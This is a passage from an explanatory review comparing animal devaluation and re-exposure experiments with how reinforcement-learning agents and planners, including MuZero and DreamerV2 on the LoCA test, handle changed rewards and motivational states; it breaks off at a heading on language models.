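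Rats gave a similar result in an experiment described in *Hierarchical Action Control*, in which they learned two sequences of actions for different outcomes. Devaluing an outcome did not reduce how often the rats performed the individual actions, but it did reduce how often they performed the sequence that earned that outcome. The rats would therefore be classed as habitual if individual actions were counted and as goal-directed if sequences were counted. The result also counts against Miller and colleagues' account, at least for sequences, because a habit that stores no value should not respond to devaluation at either level.

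The length of the test may also matter. Dezfouli and colleagues report that habitual behaviour can become goal-directed again during a long extinction test, presumably because the action sequence breaks up into single actions. A long test could therefore detect sensitivity to devaluation that a short one would miss.

### Do devaluation and the two-step task agree?

Outcome devaluation and the two-step task both change what an action leads to without letting the person take that action, and researchers have often treated them as measures of the same thing. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, gave both to the same eighteen men. In the devaluation task, the men learned which pictures on a screen earned chocolate milk and which earned tomato juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they refused any more, and went on choosing between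 pictures without receiving either drink. In the first ten of these trials, they chose the picture for the devalued drink less often. They also completed 201 trials of the two-step task.

After exclusions, 13 men had usable results on both the two-step task and the devaluation test. Those who planned more on the two-step task also adjusted more to devaluation, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.50 when planning was measured with a computational model fitted to each man's choices. Friedel and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only a positive correlation as evidence. The weaker correlation would not be statistically significant on the more usual two-tailed test, and 13 people are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

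De Wit and colleagues cite another study with the same result and a further one that used the coin task. In all of them, people who planned more on the two-step task adjusted more to devaluation. None showed a relation between adjustment and the model-free score. If habits came from model-free learning, the people who relied on it most should have kept responding after devaluation. A person's response to devaluation therefore seems to indicate planning fairly well and model-free learning poorly.

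Unlike the devaluation test, the two-step task also never requires people to work out the value of an outcome they haven't experienced since it changed. They learn by playing a machine whether it has become better or worse, and the money they win is worth the same throughout. An agent could therefore plan perfectly on the two-step task and still need incentive learning, such as tasting a devalued food, before it stopped working for that food.

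### Sensitivity without planning

A drop in responding does not prove that an agent looks ahead. At the junction, the successor-representation agent and the Dyna agent with enough replay both went right without searching through the possibilities. A rat may press less only because the lever has become less attractive as a cue for food.

A model-free agent can behave like a planner on the two-step task if its memory includes where it last won. It treats "I have just won at machine 2" as a separate state. Over many trials it learns that going right is often rewarded in that state, because machine 2 tends to stay good for a while and going right usually leads there. After an unusual transition and a win, it then switches actions as a planner would, using only stored action values. Similarly, an agent that went through the devaluation procedure many times with different foods could learn by trial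 and error to avoid whichever action had earned the food that most recently became unpleasant.

Swapping the foods reveals whether an agent uses a successor representation, but detecting a stored rule requires a kind of change that the agent did not encounter in training.

### Controls for testing a machine

An agent that keeps performing an action after its outcome is devalued needs further tests before an experimenter calls it habitual or model-free. Each explanation for its persistence makes a different prediction.

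| Possible reason for persistence | Further test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has barely learned the task | Offer an action that has never earned anything | It chooses both actions about equally |
| It has not registered the outcome's new worth | Let it consume the outcome away from the action | It acts less |
| It has filed the devaluation under another context | Devalue the outcome in the test's own setting | It acts less |
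| It is running a sequence | Count whole sequences as well as single actions | The sequence that earns the devalued outcome declines |
| It stores action values | Let the action produce the devalued outcome | It acts less after a few bad results |
| It repeats its past actions | Let the action produce the devalued outcome | It persists until another controller makes it do something else |

Several controls, such as stopping all learning, are easier with a program than with an animal. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* includes a "virtual" devaluation test, in which all learning stops after training and the simulated animal takes the test with the outcome's value at 1 and with it changed to −1. Any difference in behavior must come from how the simulated animal computes its choices. This works when the experimenter can set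 the value directly. An agent that has to discover the new value must keep learning through the devaluation phase, so the experimenter should stop its learning only when the test begins. Replay is also learning, so the experimenter should record how much of it takes place before the first choice.

An experimenter can also copy a trained agent and devalue the outcome for only one copy, which removes the need to match groups. The two copies still count as one subject, so the experimenter needs several agents trained from different random starting points. With enough agents, the experimenter can say how large an effect the test could have missed. The amount of training should vary over at least four or five levels, because Iguchi and colleagues' rats would have looked uniformly habitual if tested only after 2, 8 and 31 sessions. The number of available actions should vary too, because a choice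 between two can keep rats goal-directed, and *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies have found no habit after extensive practice.

The most useful control is to run the test on artificial agents whose workings are known before trying it on one whose workings are unknown. An experimenter can build a Q-learning agent, a planner and an agent that merely repeats itself for this purpose. If the test does not distinguish these three, its result for the unknown agent is of little use. Researchers who work with people lack this control because no existing procedure reliably produces a habit in people. De Wit and colleagues therefore could not say whether their participants had formed no habits or whether their tests could not detect them.

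## Which artificial agents would need re-exposure?

In the junction problem, the experimenter let the agent eat the bad pellet before testing it. The usual devaluation test on a program does the same, so devaluation and re-exposure happen together. The test therefore can't show whether the agent would have kept working for the pellet until it ate one again, as Balleine and Dickinson's rats did.

To separate the two, the experimenter needs to change the pellet's value without feeding the agent. Experimenters do this in rats by changing hunger or thirst. A program can also have a motivational state, which is a variable that changes how much reward an outcome brings.

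### A pellet that is worth nothing to a full agent

Left still leads to the pellet and right to the sucrose, but the pellet now gives a reward of 10 when the agent is hungry and 0 when it is sated, while sucrose gives 6 in either state. The experimenter trains the agent only while it is hungry, so it learns values of 9 for left and 5.4 for right. The experimenter then switches the agent to sated without giving it any food and returns it to the junction. Left is now worth 0, so the agent should go right.

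Whether a planner needs re-exposure depends on where it gets its rewards. Some planners can consult the reward function, the rule that turns an outcome and a bodily state into a number. A chess program, for example, is given the rule that checkmate wins and needn't learn it by playing. At the junction, a planner with this access looks up the reward for eating a pellet when sated, gets 0, and goes right on its first trial, although it has never eaten a pellet while sated.

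Other planners have only a reward model, which estimates reward from the rewards they have received. The simplest reward model keeps one number per food and ignores hunger. Its number for the pellet is 10, so the agent values left at 9 and keeps going left. If the experimenter then puts the agent next to a pellet, away from the junction, it eats the pellet and receives a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate drops from 10 to 5 and the value of left drops to 4.5. That is below the value of right, 5.4, so the agent goes right the next time it reaches the junction, without having gone left again. Balleine and Dickinson's rats changed in the same way.

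The agent stops behaving like the rats when it gets hungry again. Its estimate is still 5, so it goes right and misses a pellet worth 10. It goes left only after it eats a pellet while hungry, which raises the estimate to 7.5 and the value of left to 6.75. An agent like this needs re-exposure after every change of state. It also loses whatever it learned before training, because the pellets it eats while hungry overwrite the earlier estimate. Lopez and colleagues' rats remembered what they had learned before training and used it much later.

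### Reward models that include hunger

An agent can do better if its reward model takes hunger as an input. But when the agent is tested sated, the model must predict reward for a combination of outcome and hunger level that was absent from training, so the result depends on how the model generalises.

Suppose the model is a table with a separate entry for each food in each state. The entries for the sated state still hold the designer's initial values. If these are 0, both paths look worthless and the agent chooses at random. Eating a pellet while sated doesn't help, since it leaves that entry at 0. The agent starts to prefer the right-hand path only after it has drunk sucrose while sated.

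A second kind of model computes the reward of each food as

a + b × hunger

where hunger is 1 or 0 and each food has its own a and b. If the agent has only ever been hungry, its experience fixes the sum of a and b but not how the sum divides between them. If both weights start at 0 and change in equal steps, they end at 5 and 5 for the pellet and 3 and 3 for the sucrose. A sated agent then expects 5 from the pellet and 3 from the sucrose, values left at 4.5 and right at 2.7, and goes left. One pellet eaten while sated lowers the pellet's a to 2.5, because b has no effect when hunger is 0. Left is now worth 2.25, and the agent goes right. Once hungry again, it expects 7.5 from a pellet and goes left, as it should.

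With different training, the same model needs no re-exposure. Suppose the agent had sometimes been only half hungry (hunger at 0.5), and the pellet had then given 5 and the sucrose 6. The only weights that fit are 0 and 10 for the pellet and 6 and 0 for the sucrose. This agent correctly expects nothing from a pellet when sated, although it has never been sated, and goes right at once. Dickinson and Balleine give the same kind of explanation for rats that valued dilute sucrose when thirsty, which is that the rats' earlier experience already covered the case.

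The third kind of model averages the value of remembered meals, weighting each by how similar the agent's bodily state was then to its state now. Say the agent has eaten 100 pellets, all while hungry, and each was worth 10. When it is sated, each of those memories has a weight of 0.1, so the average is still 10 and the agent goes left. Eating one pellet while sated, worth 0, only lowers the average to 100 ÷ 11, or 9.1. The agent needs seven such pellets before the average, 100 ÷ 17 or 5.9, falls below the 6 it expects from sucrose. When it is hungry again, those seven pellets count for little, and it goes left. The average ignores order, so the agent could have eaten them before or after training. Of the agents in this section, this one comes closest to the thirsty rats.

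A reward model could also learn from sources other than eating. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2025) considers how a reward function could itself be learned, including cases where one individual adopts the incentives another seeks. An agent that could learn this way might stop working for pellets after watching a sated companion ignore them. To test whether consumption is necessary, an experimenter would have to rule out this kind of learning, which is easy with a single program but harder with rats housed together.

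### Agents that store action values

However many pellets a Q-learning agent eats while sated, if it eats them away from the junction it still goes left, because its stored value for going left remains 9. Re-exposure does make it relearn faster, though. With a learning rate of 0.5, an agent that has eaten no pellets while sated makes three trips to the left before it switches. The first trip leaves the value for going left unchanged, because the pellet's stored value is still 10 when the agent arrives. If the agent has already eaten one pellet while sated, the pellet's stored value is 5 when it arrives, and it switches after two trips. An experimenter who counted choices over a whole rewarded session could mistake this faster relearning for the kind of re-exposure effect seen in rats. Scoring only the first choice, or testing without food, avoids the mistake.

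Some model-free agents do switch at once. The model in *Reward Bases* keeps a separate action value for each type of reward, trains each with its own prediction error, and adds them up with weights that depend on bodily state. Left has a pellet value of 9 and right has a sucrose value of 5.4. When the agent is sated on pellets, their weight falls to 0, and so does the value of left. The agent then goes right without planning or re-exposure. Unlike standard model-free learning, the model can reproduce the broad pattern of dopamine responses in rats that had filled up on one of two foods and then saw a cue for the lever they could press.

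In *Theory of reinforcement learning and motivation in the basal ganglia*, Bogacz proposes a related scheme for the brain. An action's positive consequences, such as nutrition, count in proportion to the current motivational state, and its negative consequences, such as effort, are stored separately. If hunger scales the value of both pellets and sucrose, a sated agent of this type would immediately value both less.

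In both schemes the designer specifies how much each reward counts in each state, so the agent can read an outcome's current worth even though it learns its action values. If an agent had to learn these weights by consuming each food in each state, it would need re-exposure, like the planner with a learned reward model. The same applies to a successor-representation agent, which needs re-exposure if it has to learn its rewards but not if it can read them directly. A Dyna agent with a learned reward model needs re-exposure and then enough replay to propagate the new reward back to the junction.

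The table gives each agent's first choice in three tests. Each agent always trains while hungry, and when it eats pellets while sated, it does so away from the junction. The correct choices are right, right and left, in that order.

| Agent | Sated, no sated pellet yet | After eating sated pellets | Hungry again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with readable reward | Right | Right | Left |
| Planner, one learned number per food | Left | Right, after one | Right (wrong) |
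| Planner, weights for hunger, always fully hungry in training | Left | Right, after one | Left |
| Planner, weights for hunger, sometimes half hungry in training | Right | Right | Left |
| Planner, average over remembered meals | Left | Right, after seven | Left |
| Q-learning | Left | Left | Left |
| Separate action values for each food, fixed weights | Right | Right | Left |

An agent needs re-exposure if it goes left in the first test and right in the second. The three agents that do this all look up the outcome's worth when they choose, and have to learn that worth by consuming the outcome. The last test distinguishes the agent that stores one number per food from the other two. As a control, an experimenter should also keep a copy of the agent sated for the same length of time without any food. If that copy also goes right in the second test, something other than eating changed its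 choice.

### Dayan's two kinds of motivation

Several theorists have built motivational states into reinforcement-learning models of animals, and their models make different predictions about re-exposure. Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2001) begins with two findings that a standard agent doesn't reproduce. In the first, rats that needed salt for the first time preferred a flavour that had earlier come with salt, before they could learn that salt was now good. A standard agent could include the lack of salt in its state, but that would affect its choices only through further learning. In the second, from the 1995 experiment, full rats cut back the last action of a sequence at once but the first action only after eating pellets while full.

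Dayan's model deals with the two findings separately. Its evaluator predicts how much reward a situation will bring through two routes. The hard-wired route rates an outcome according to the animal's present needs, so its reward is readable. The other route learns values from experience in the ordinary way. A cue gains access to the hard-wired route by coming to stand in for the outcome it predicts, and this link is stronger when the outcome follows sooner. In Dayan's simulation the two routes together always predict the correct reward, but the hard-wired share shrinks as the delay grows. An event close to the food should therefore lose its pull as soon as the need disappears, while a more distant one should lose less of it. Similarly, in Byrnes's account, narrow predictions about the body fade with distance.

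A second part chooses actions by their advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the situation the agent is in:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An agent that always goes left at the junction has a state value (V) of 9 there, so the advantage is 0 for left and −3.6 for right. Dayan computes part of the advantage from a successor representation and a stored worth for the outcome. During re-exposure, the animal consumes the outcome in its new state and lowers that stored worth, which lowers the advantage and so affects its actions.

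In the simulation, the agent chooses between a useful action, which has a small penalty and usually earns a reward of 1 three steps later, and a useless one with no penalty or reward. The useful action's advantage starts below 0 because of the penalty, rises as the agent discovers the reward, and returns to 0 as the agent learns to choose the action every time. Dayan finds that re-exposure can affect the choice only between roughly rounds 25 and 75 of training. After that, the value of the situation drives the action, and part of this value comes from the hard-wired route.

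Dayan's model implies that a heavily trained animal should respond to a change in its needs at once, without tasting anything. This conflicts with the common description of habits as insensitive to the value of their outcomes, though Dayan acknowledges in a footnote that the evidence on habits was unclear. Burton and Balleine's view that hunger acts directly on habits is consistent with the prediction. So is the weaker effect of re-exposure in heavily trained rats, although Dickinson and colleagues explained it differently. Dayan calls the model incomplete and had not yet worked out how an action turns into a habit as its advantage approaches 0.

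Dayan and Balleine developed the separation between Pavlovian and instrumental motivation in a 2002 review, *Reward, Motivation, and Reinforcement Learning*. This separation leads to the same expectation, that learned actions depend on re-exposure in a way that responses to cues do not.

### Motivation as a table of worths

*A normative perspective on motivation* (Niv, Joel and Dayan, 2006) treats a motivational state, such as hunger or thirst, as a mapping from outcomes to utilities, or how much each outcome is worth to the animal in that state. A goal-directed animal chooses the expected outcome with the highest utility, so a change of state can change its choice. If the mapping is available for every state, the animal is equivalent to the planner with a readable reward and doesn't need re-exposure. If it has to learn the mapping by consuming outcomes, it needs re-exposure to each outcome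 in each new state. The experiments with hungry and thirsty rats suggest that rats do need re-exposure.

Their proposal for habits is more specific. A habit can direct an animal correctly only in motivational states that occurred during training. In a new state, the utilities can still affect how vigorously the animal performs the habit, whatever its outcome. This matches a Q-learning agent that treats hunger as part of its state. If the agent trained only while hungry, it has no stored values for being sated, so it has no learned basis for choosing a direction at the junction. If it had trained both hungry and sated, it would have learned that left is worth 9 when hungry and 0 when sated. When sated, it would then go right at once, as a planner does, without representing the pellet.

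A sensible designer trains an agent across the whole range of conditions it will meet, including every level of hunger. An agent trained this way will pass the sated test whatever its algorithm, so the test is informative only if the agent has never chosen at the junction while sated. The experimenter can let it be sated elsewhere, which is roughly what Lopez and colleagues did with thirst.

Motivation affects vigour because an agent that earns more reward per minute loses more by being idle, so it should act faster. Niv (2007) discusses this energizing effect alongside the directing effect of motivation and connects both to dopamine. Experimenters can therefore measure vigour as well as choice. If a sated agent still goes left but moves more slowly, and is also slower to reach the sucrose, its state has changed how hard it works without changing what it works for. That could happen without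 re-exposure, and it would not show that the agent had revalued the pellet.

### Reward as a return to balance

In the models so far, the designer decides how much a pellet is worth to a hungry agent. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the body's needs. They describe the body as a list of quantities, such as glucose and temperature, each with an ideal level or set point. Drive is the distance from the set points,

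D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where h is the present level of a quantity, h* is its set point, H stands for all the levels together, and n and m shape the curve. The reward of an outcome that changes the levels by K is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If n and m are both 1 and a pellet supplies 10 units of energy, an agent that is 10 units below its set point gets a reward of 10. An agent 5 units below gets 0, because the pellet takes it to 5 units above, and an agent already at the set point gets −10. The pellet's reward therefore depends on the agent's state, and nobody has to specify a separate reward for each one.

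Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises discounted reward of this kind also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided the discount factor is below 1. Suppose drive starts at 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. If drive falls to 4 and then to 0, the rewards are 6 and 4, totalling 9.6 after discounting. If it falls to 8 and then to 0, the rewards are 2 and 8, totalling 9.2. The first path earns more because it reduces drive sooner. Without discounting, both paths would earn 10, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the faster one.

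In their framework, whether an agent needs re-exposure depends on its learning algorithm. The model-free version learns action values for each combination of internal and external state, so it must act in a state before it can value actions there. In one simulation, an agent that started 30 units from its set point and at first chose actions at random never moved more than 40 units from that point in a million trials. It learned to avoid dangerous states without entering them, but it had no experience of any states further out.

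The model-based version learns which outcome each action brings and how much of each quantity that outcome supplies. When choosing, it computes the drive reduction from its present state. At the junction, it expects a pellet with 10 units of energy on the left but is only 5 units short, so it computes a reward of 0. It goes right without having eaten a pellet in that state. Keramati and Gutkin's planner therefore predicts that animals adjust to changes in hunger or thirst immediately, but the lever-pressing rats did not. Either the rats' goal-directed system can't use such a formula, or it doesn't rely on the result.

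The planner does need re-exposure when the outcome itself changes, though not when only its appetite decreases. In another simulation, a lever first delivers 1 g of food and later only 0.125 g. The agent still expects 1 g, so it waits as long as usual before its next press. When it receives the smaller amount, it presses in a burst until it has made up the shortfall.

Keramati and Gutkin also separate what an animal senses from what reaches its body. They use an experiment from 1969 in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water in the mouth. The green key then stopped working and a new yellow key was introduced. It gave one group water in the mouth and the other group the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Only the first group switched to the yellow key. In the model, an animal estimates the benefit of a drink from its taste and smell, so water that bypasses the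 mouth brings no reward even though it quenches thirst. On this account, re-exposure through a stomach tube should teach a rat nothing about the value of a food. The equivalent for a program would be to change its energy level without letting it observe the pellet.

Before treating persistence as a failure to update, the experimenter also has to confirm that the pellet is worth less to the agent in the test state. Some foods seem to be rewarding beyond any need they satisfy, and Keramati and Gutkin's account of overeating represents this with a bonus that doesn't depend on drive. Their simulated agent settles at its set point when it eats ordinary food, and above it when it eats a food with the bonus and the same nutritional content. If the pellet at the junction carried a bonus of 7, it would still be worth 7 to the sated agent, left would be worth 6.3, and going left would be correct.

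### Two systems that may share one model

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) try to explain computationally why the motivational effect of cues can change without re-exposure to the outcome, while changes in actions often require it. They argue that responses to cues can also be model-based, meaning that the animal predicts which outcome is coming and values it according to its present state.

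A planner searches through possible futures and needs a value for each outcome it reaches. If these values come from memory, a rat that is short of salt for the first time has only bad memories of strong salt, and planning cannot supply a good value. Dayan and Berridge give an equation for a planner's values in a new state, which are correct provided that the brain does not need to learn, in that state, how rewarding each outcome is. This condition distinguishes readable reward from learned reward. They think that salt cues meet the condition, while learned actions may not, because those may rely on a memory of how pleasant the outcome was.

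Dayan and Berridge's argument also covers the formula with κ for cue-triggered wanting, which looks model-free. To use it, the animal must know which taste a cue predicts, separate the reward it expects next from later rewards, and have a factor for each change from one bodily state to another. An agent with all this information already has a model. They don't offer a complete algorithm to replace the formula, and say that none has been proposed yet.

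Some biological evidence suggests that cues and actions get their values in different ways. Rats whose neocortex has been removed still respond appropriately to what they learned about salt when they come to need it, so some of this valuation must happen deeper in the brain. Drugs that block dopamine weaken the motivational effect of cues but leave incentive learning intact. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reported that a food cue released less dopamine after rats had eaten until sated, although they had not experienced the cue together with the devalued food. This happened with both food-specific and general satiety. General satiety is the better test of whether cues need re-exposure, because producing specific satiety re-exposes the rats to the food.

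Dayan and Berridge still regard the matter as open, and consider the possibility that cues and actions both draw on a single model. Daw and colleagues had suggested that tasting a food makes a planner more certain of a value it already has. A prediction from a cue doesn't require estimating whether an action causes the outcome, so it might be certain enough to control behaviour without a taste, while a prediction about an action might not. For a program, an experimenter could settle this by inspecting the planner's value estimate for the pellet the agent is sated on before re-exposure. If the estimate is already 0 and the agent still goes left, the agent has the right value but gives it too little weight. If the estimate is still 10, the agent lacks the updated value.

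They also propose that long training can make an agent's prediction of the outcome less specific, which they call defocusing. A rat might at first expect a particular sugar pellet and later only something tasty. Illness caused by that pellet would then not change the vaguer expectation, and the rat would keep working until it tasted the pellet and was disgusted. Edward Tolman had a similar idea about a 1952 experiment. Rats that had long run through a maze for water kept seeking water when they were hungry instead of thirsty, and switched to the food only after they had eaten it while hungry.

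A defocused planner, which expects something tasty rather than a specific food, would need re-exposure after heavy training and look like a habitual agent until then. Dayan and Berridge expect this problem mostly when an animal has learned to dislike one food, and less when its hunger changes, since hunger can act on all tasty things together. They also point out that a blurred expectation, unlike a stored value, can respond to news that a food no longer belongs in the category of tasty things. For example, someone drawn by the smell of street food may lose interest after reading that the food sold in one city is unhygienic. An agent that keeps going left after one food has been devalued, but changes course when it learns something about that food's category, is still using a model.

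## How have trained agents and language models done on such tests?

The junction problem has only a few states, and each agent keeps what it learns in a table. Most modern agents use neural networks, in which an update meant for one situation can also change predictions about others. An agent that should pass a devaluation test in theory may therefore fail it after training.

### A reward that falls in one place

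*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for reinforcement-learning agents called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). Its design is based on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and animals. The agent moves around an environment where a run can end at either of two places, T1 and T2. In Phase 1, reaching T1 gives a reward of 4, reaching T2 gives 2, and all other steps give 0. The agent barely discounts later rewards, so once it has learned the task it heads for T1 from almost anywhere.

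In Phase 2, the reward at T1 drops to 1. Every run starts near T1, beyond a one-way passage, so the agent keeps collecting the smaller reward but can't reach the rest of the environment. In Phase 3, it can start anywhere again. It should now go to T2 from the middle, but it can only know this by applying what it learned near T1 to places it hasn't visited since Phase 1. Phase 2 is equivalent to feeding the junction agent bad pellets without letting it pass through the junction.

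During Phase 3, van Seijen and colleagues pause learning at regular intervals, start the agent midway between the two places, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit. They call the total shortfall over training the LoCA regret. A planner that adjusts at once would have a regret of 0, while an agent that missed T2 in every test for 10,000 training steps and then always reached it would have a regret of 10,000.

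They first tried simple agents on a grid of 25 by 4 squares. The table gives regret in thousands, averaged over 10 runs. The middle column is for agents that learned the task from scratch with T1 already giving a reward of 1. Sarsa(λ) is a model-free method like Q-learning, but it passes each reward back over many steps at once.

| Agent | From scratch | After Phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |
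| Sarsa(λ) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Planner | 7.3 | 0 |
| Planner whose states include an irrelevant feature | 33.0 | 0 |
| Planner that updates only the value of its current state | 10.3 | 1.7 |

Sarsa(λ) and the planner with the irrelevant feature learn about equally fast from scratch, so you can't tell from learning speed which one plans. After Phases 1 and 2, the planner goes to T2 from the first test on.

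However, an agent with a model can still fail if the model predicts several steps at once, assuming the agent will keep behaving as it has so far. An agent with a five-step model had less regret than one with a one-step model when trained from scratch (34.5 against 43.0), but far more after Phases 1 and 2 (34.8 against 1.7). Five steps from T1, the five-step model holds a single total that includes the old reward of 4, and the agent cannot correct that total during Phase 2. A Q-learning agent fails for much the same reason.

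Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a 2019 system that had learned Atari games, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model, on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom with the car almost at rest. MuZero's regret was 2.2 thousand in its best setting and between 2.5 and 6.1 thousand in five others, compared with 7.3 thousand for Sarsa(λ), a model-free agent. MuZero adjusted faster than Sarsa(λ) but was still some way from a planner's score of 0, even though the task is much simpler than chess. A second system, PlaNet, never learned Mountain Car, so it received no score.

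### Why the planners failed

In Phase 3, the agent learns from the whole environment again, so almost any reinforcement-learning agent will eventually find T2. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, therefore moved the test into Phase 2. They freeze learning from time to time, start the agent anywhere in the environment, and compare its average reward with the best possible. Because the agent cannot learn during the test, the test serves the same purpose as an extinction test, even though T1 and T2 still give reward. An agent counts as adaptive if it comes close to the best possible reward in both Phases 1 and 2.

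The first experiment tested three simple planners on a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. All three learned equally well in Phase 1, but only one adapted in Phase 2. The other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, while Sarsa(λ), a model-free agent that doesn't plan, kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. Ranking the agents by reward alone would therefore have put Sarsa(λ) above the two failed planners.

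They then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which both learn a model of their environment from images. PlaNet uses the model to search for a good sequence of actions, while DreamerV2 uses it to generate imagined experience to train on, as a Dyna agent does. The task was to move the tip of a two-jointed arm onto one of two targets in opposite corners. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the agent earned reward for every step the tip was on a target. One target had a one-way passage around it and served as T1.

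Both systems train on a replay buffer, a large store of past experience. In one version of the experiment, Wan and colleagues kept the buffer when the reward changed. In another, they emptied it at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 runs of random behaviour. Neither system adapted in Phase 2 in either version, and DreamerV2's predicted rewards for each position of the arm show why. With the old buffer, it still overestimated the reward at T1 because so much of its training data came from Phase 1. With the new buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions everywhere else were completely wrong. It had no data from outside the T1 area to train on, and its network had overwritten what it had learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

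Old visits in the buffer can keep the reward model's estimate for T1 too high. As a simplified case, suppose the model learns T1's average reward over the whole buffer. With 1,000 old visits worth 4 and 1,000 new ones worth 1, the average is 2.5, so the model still rates T1 above T2, which is worth 2. The average falls below 2 only when new visits outnumber old ones by more than two to one. Rats that had eaten many pellets while hungry were slow to learn that pellets are worth less on a full stomach, possibly for a similar reason.

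Wan and colleagues identify four causes of failure altogether.

| Cause | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| The agent updates only the value of the state it is in | A simple planner, and probably MuZero |
| The model's predictions depend on the agent's earlier behaviour | A simple planner with a two-step model |
| Old experience swamps the new | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with the old buffer |
| The network forgets places that the agent no longer visits | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with the new buffer |

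None of these causes is a habit in the psychologist's sense. DreamerV2 had a model of its environment and a chance to learn T1's new value, but it still failed, either because it didn't learn that value or because it forgot the others. Controls in machine tests should therefore include reading the agent's reward predictions before and after devaluation, for both the changed and unchanged outcomes.

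Wan and colleagues got an agent to pass the test by adapting a version of Dyna that uses a simple linear model, in which learning about one state affects the predictions for only a few others. The original version failed in Phase 2 because it practised on artificial states that never occur in the environment. Once the agent practised on states it had recently visited, it came close to the best possible reward. A neural-network version of the same idea failed, even with the best of many settings, and with longer training in Phase 2 the network eventually forgot the reward at T2 completely.

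### Repairs and their price

Later work mostly tries to avoid having to choose between keeping outdated experience and forgetting. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that PlaNet and DreamerV2 both adapt in Phase 2 if they discard old experience only from the region where new experience is arriving. They failed as before with an ordinary buffer, which discards the oldest experience first regardless of region. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) instead gives the agent separate models for different parts of the environment, so that a change in one part leaves the models of the others intact. Over 10 runs, the ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer agents in that study again learned Phase 1 and failed in Phase 2.

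Two papers from 2026 study the same trade-off when the environment's dynamics change instead of its rewards. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent based on DreamerV3 that monitors its own prediction errors and discards old experience when those errors suggest a change in the environment. This could be risky on LoCA, because the agent would be left with experience from the T1 area alone, much like DreamerV2 with its buffer emptied.

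In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the experimenters trained simulated walking robots for 40,000 frames, weakened or damaged their actuators, and measured performance over the next 90,000 frames. Favouring recent experience helped when the change was permanent, but hurt when the change came and went or when there was no change.

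Hunger also comes and goes, so an agent that discarded its old experience of pellets each time its appetite changed would have to relearn their worth every time, as the planner with one learned number per food did. The forgetting that helps an agent pass LoCA might therefore make it worse at handling motivational states. None of these experiments tested this, because they all changed the environment rather than the agent.

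LoCA also doesn't show whether an agent needs re-exposure, because every agent gets plenty of it in Phase 2. To test this, an experimenter would have to change what T1 is worth by changing the agent's own state, then compare agents that had visited T1 in the new state with agents that had not. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out other limits. The environment resets after every run, and the change is narrow, affecting only a single reward. It concludes that learning a model and planning with it do not guarantee that an agent can revise outdated knowledge and keep the rest.

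### Agents built with both kinds of control

Any habit-like behaviour in the LoCA experiments is a by-product of training, but other researchers deliberately build habitual and goal-directed control into an agent. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a single network for both. The network's input includes a pair of numbers called the agent's "intention". When the agent acts habitually, it draws the intention at random from a fixed distribution, and reinforcement learning trains the network to earn reward with such draws. When it acts for a goal, it searches for an intention whose predicted result matches the goal, without changing the network.

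During training, the agent minimises

free energy = prediction error + difference between the two distributions of intention

The first term makes the agent learn what its intentions lead to. The second keeps the intentions the agent infers from what happened close to the ones it draws at random, so that skills learned in one mode are available in the other. Han and colleagues' simulated robot first learns habits and then plans towards goals it has not trained for.

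After devaluation, an agent in the habitual mode would go on as before until more reward training changed the network, while in the other mode it would change course as soon as it had a new goal. But Han and colleagues define a goal as a state to reach, such as a position or a view, and keep it separate from reward. If the agent changes direction when an experimenter sets a different goal, this shows that it can follow the goal it is given. It doesn't show that the agent would have abandoned the old goal by itself once the outcome became worthless, which is what a devaluation test measures.

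Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built a language-model agent that acts out everyday life in a 3D environment. They took 571 everyday habits from earlier studies, and a language model chooses some to suit each character and gives each one a strength H between 0 and 1. When something in the scene resembles a habit's cue, the habit becomes a candidate action. A second component proposes actions that serve the current goal, imagines their consequences, and gives every candidate a value Q, which the agent rescales to run from 0 to 1. It then performs the action with the highest total

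U = w × Q + (1 − w) × H

where w is the weight on goal-directed control and falls when the character is stressed, tired or mentally overloaded.

Invented numbers can illustrate how such an agent would respond to devaluation. A character has a habit of taking a biscuit, with H = 0.8. The biscuits have gone stale, so Q for taking one is only 0.1, while an apple has Q = 0.9 and no habit attached. If the character is relaxed and w is 0.6, the apple scores 0.54 and the biscuit 0.38. Under stress, with w at 0.3, the apple scores 0.27 and the biscuit 0.59. The agent would therefore pass the test when relaxed and fail it under stress. Its failure would not show how habits form, because the designers built the habits in. Bao and colleagues aimed for believable behaviour, which they evaluated partly through studies with 94 human participants.

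### Language models and changed rewards

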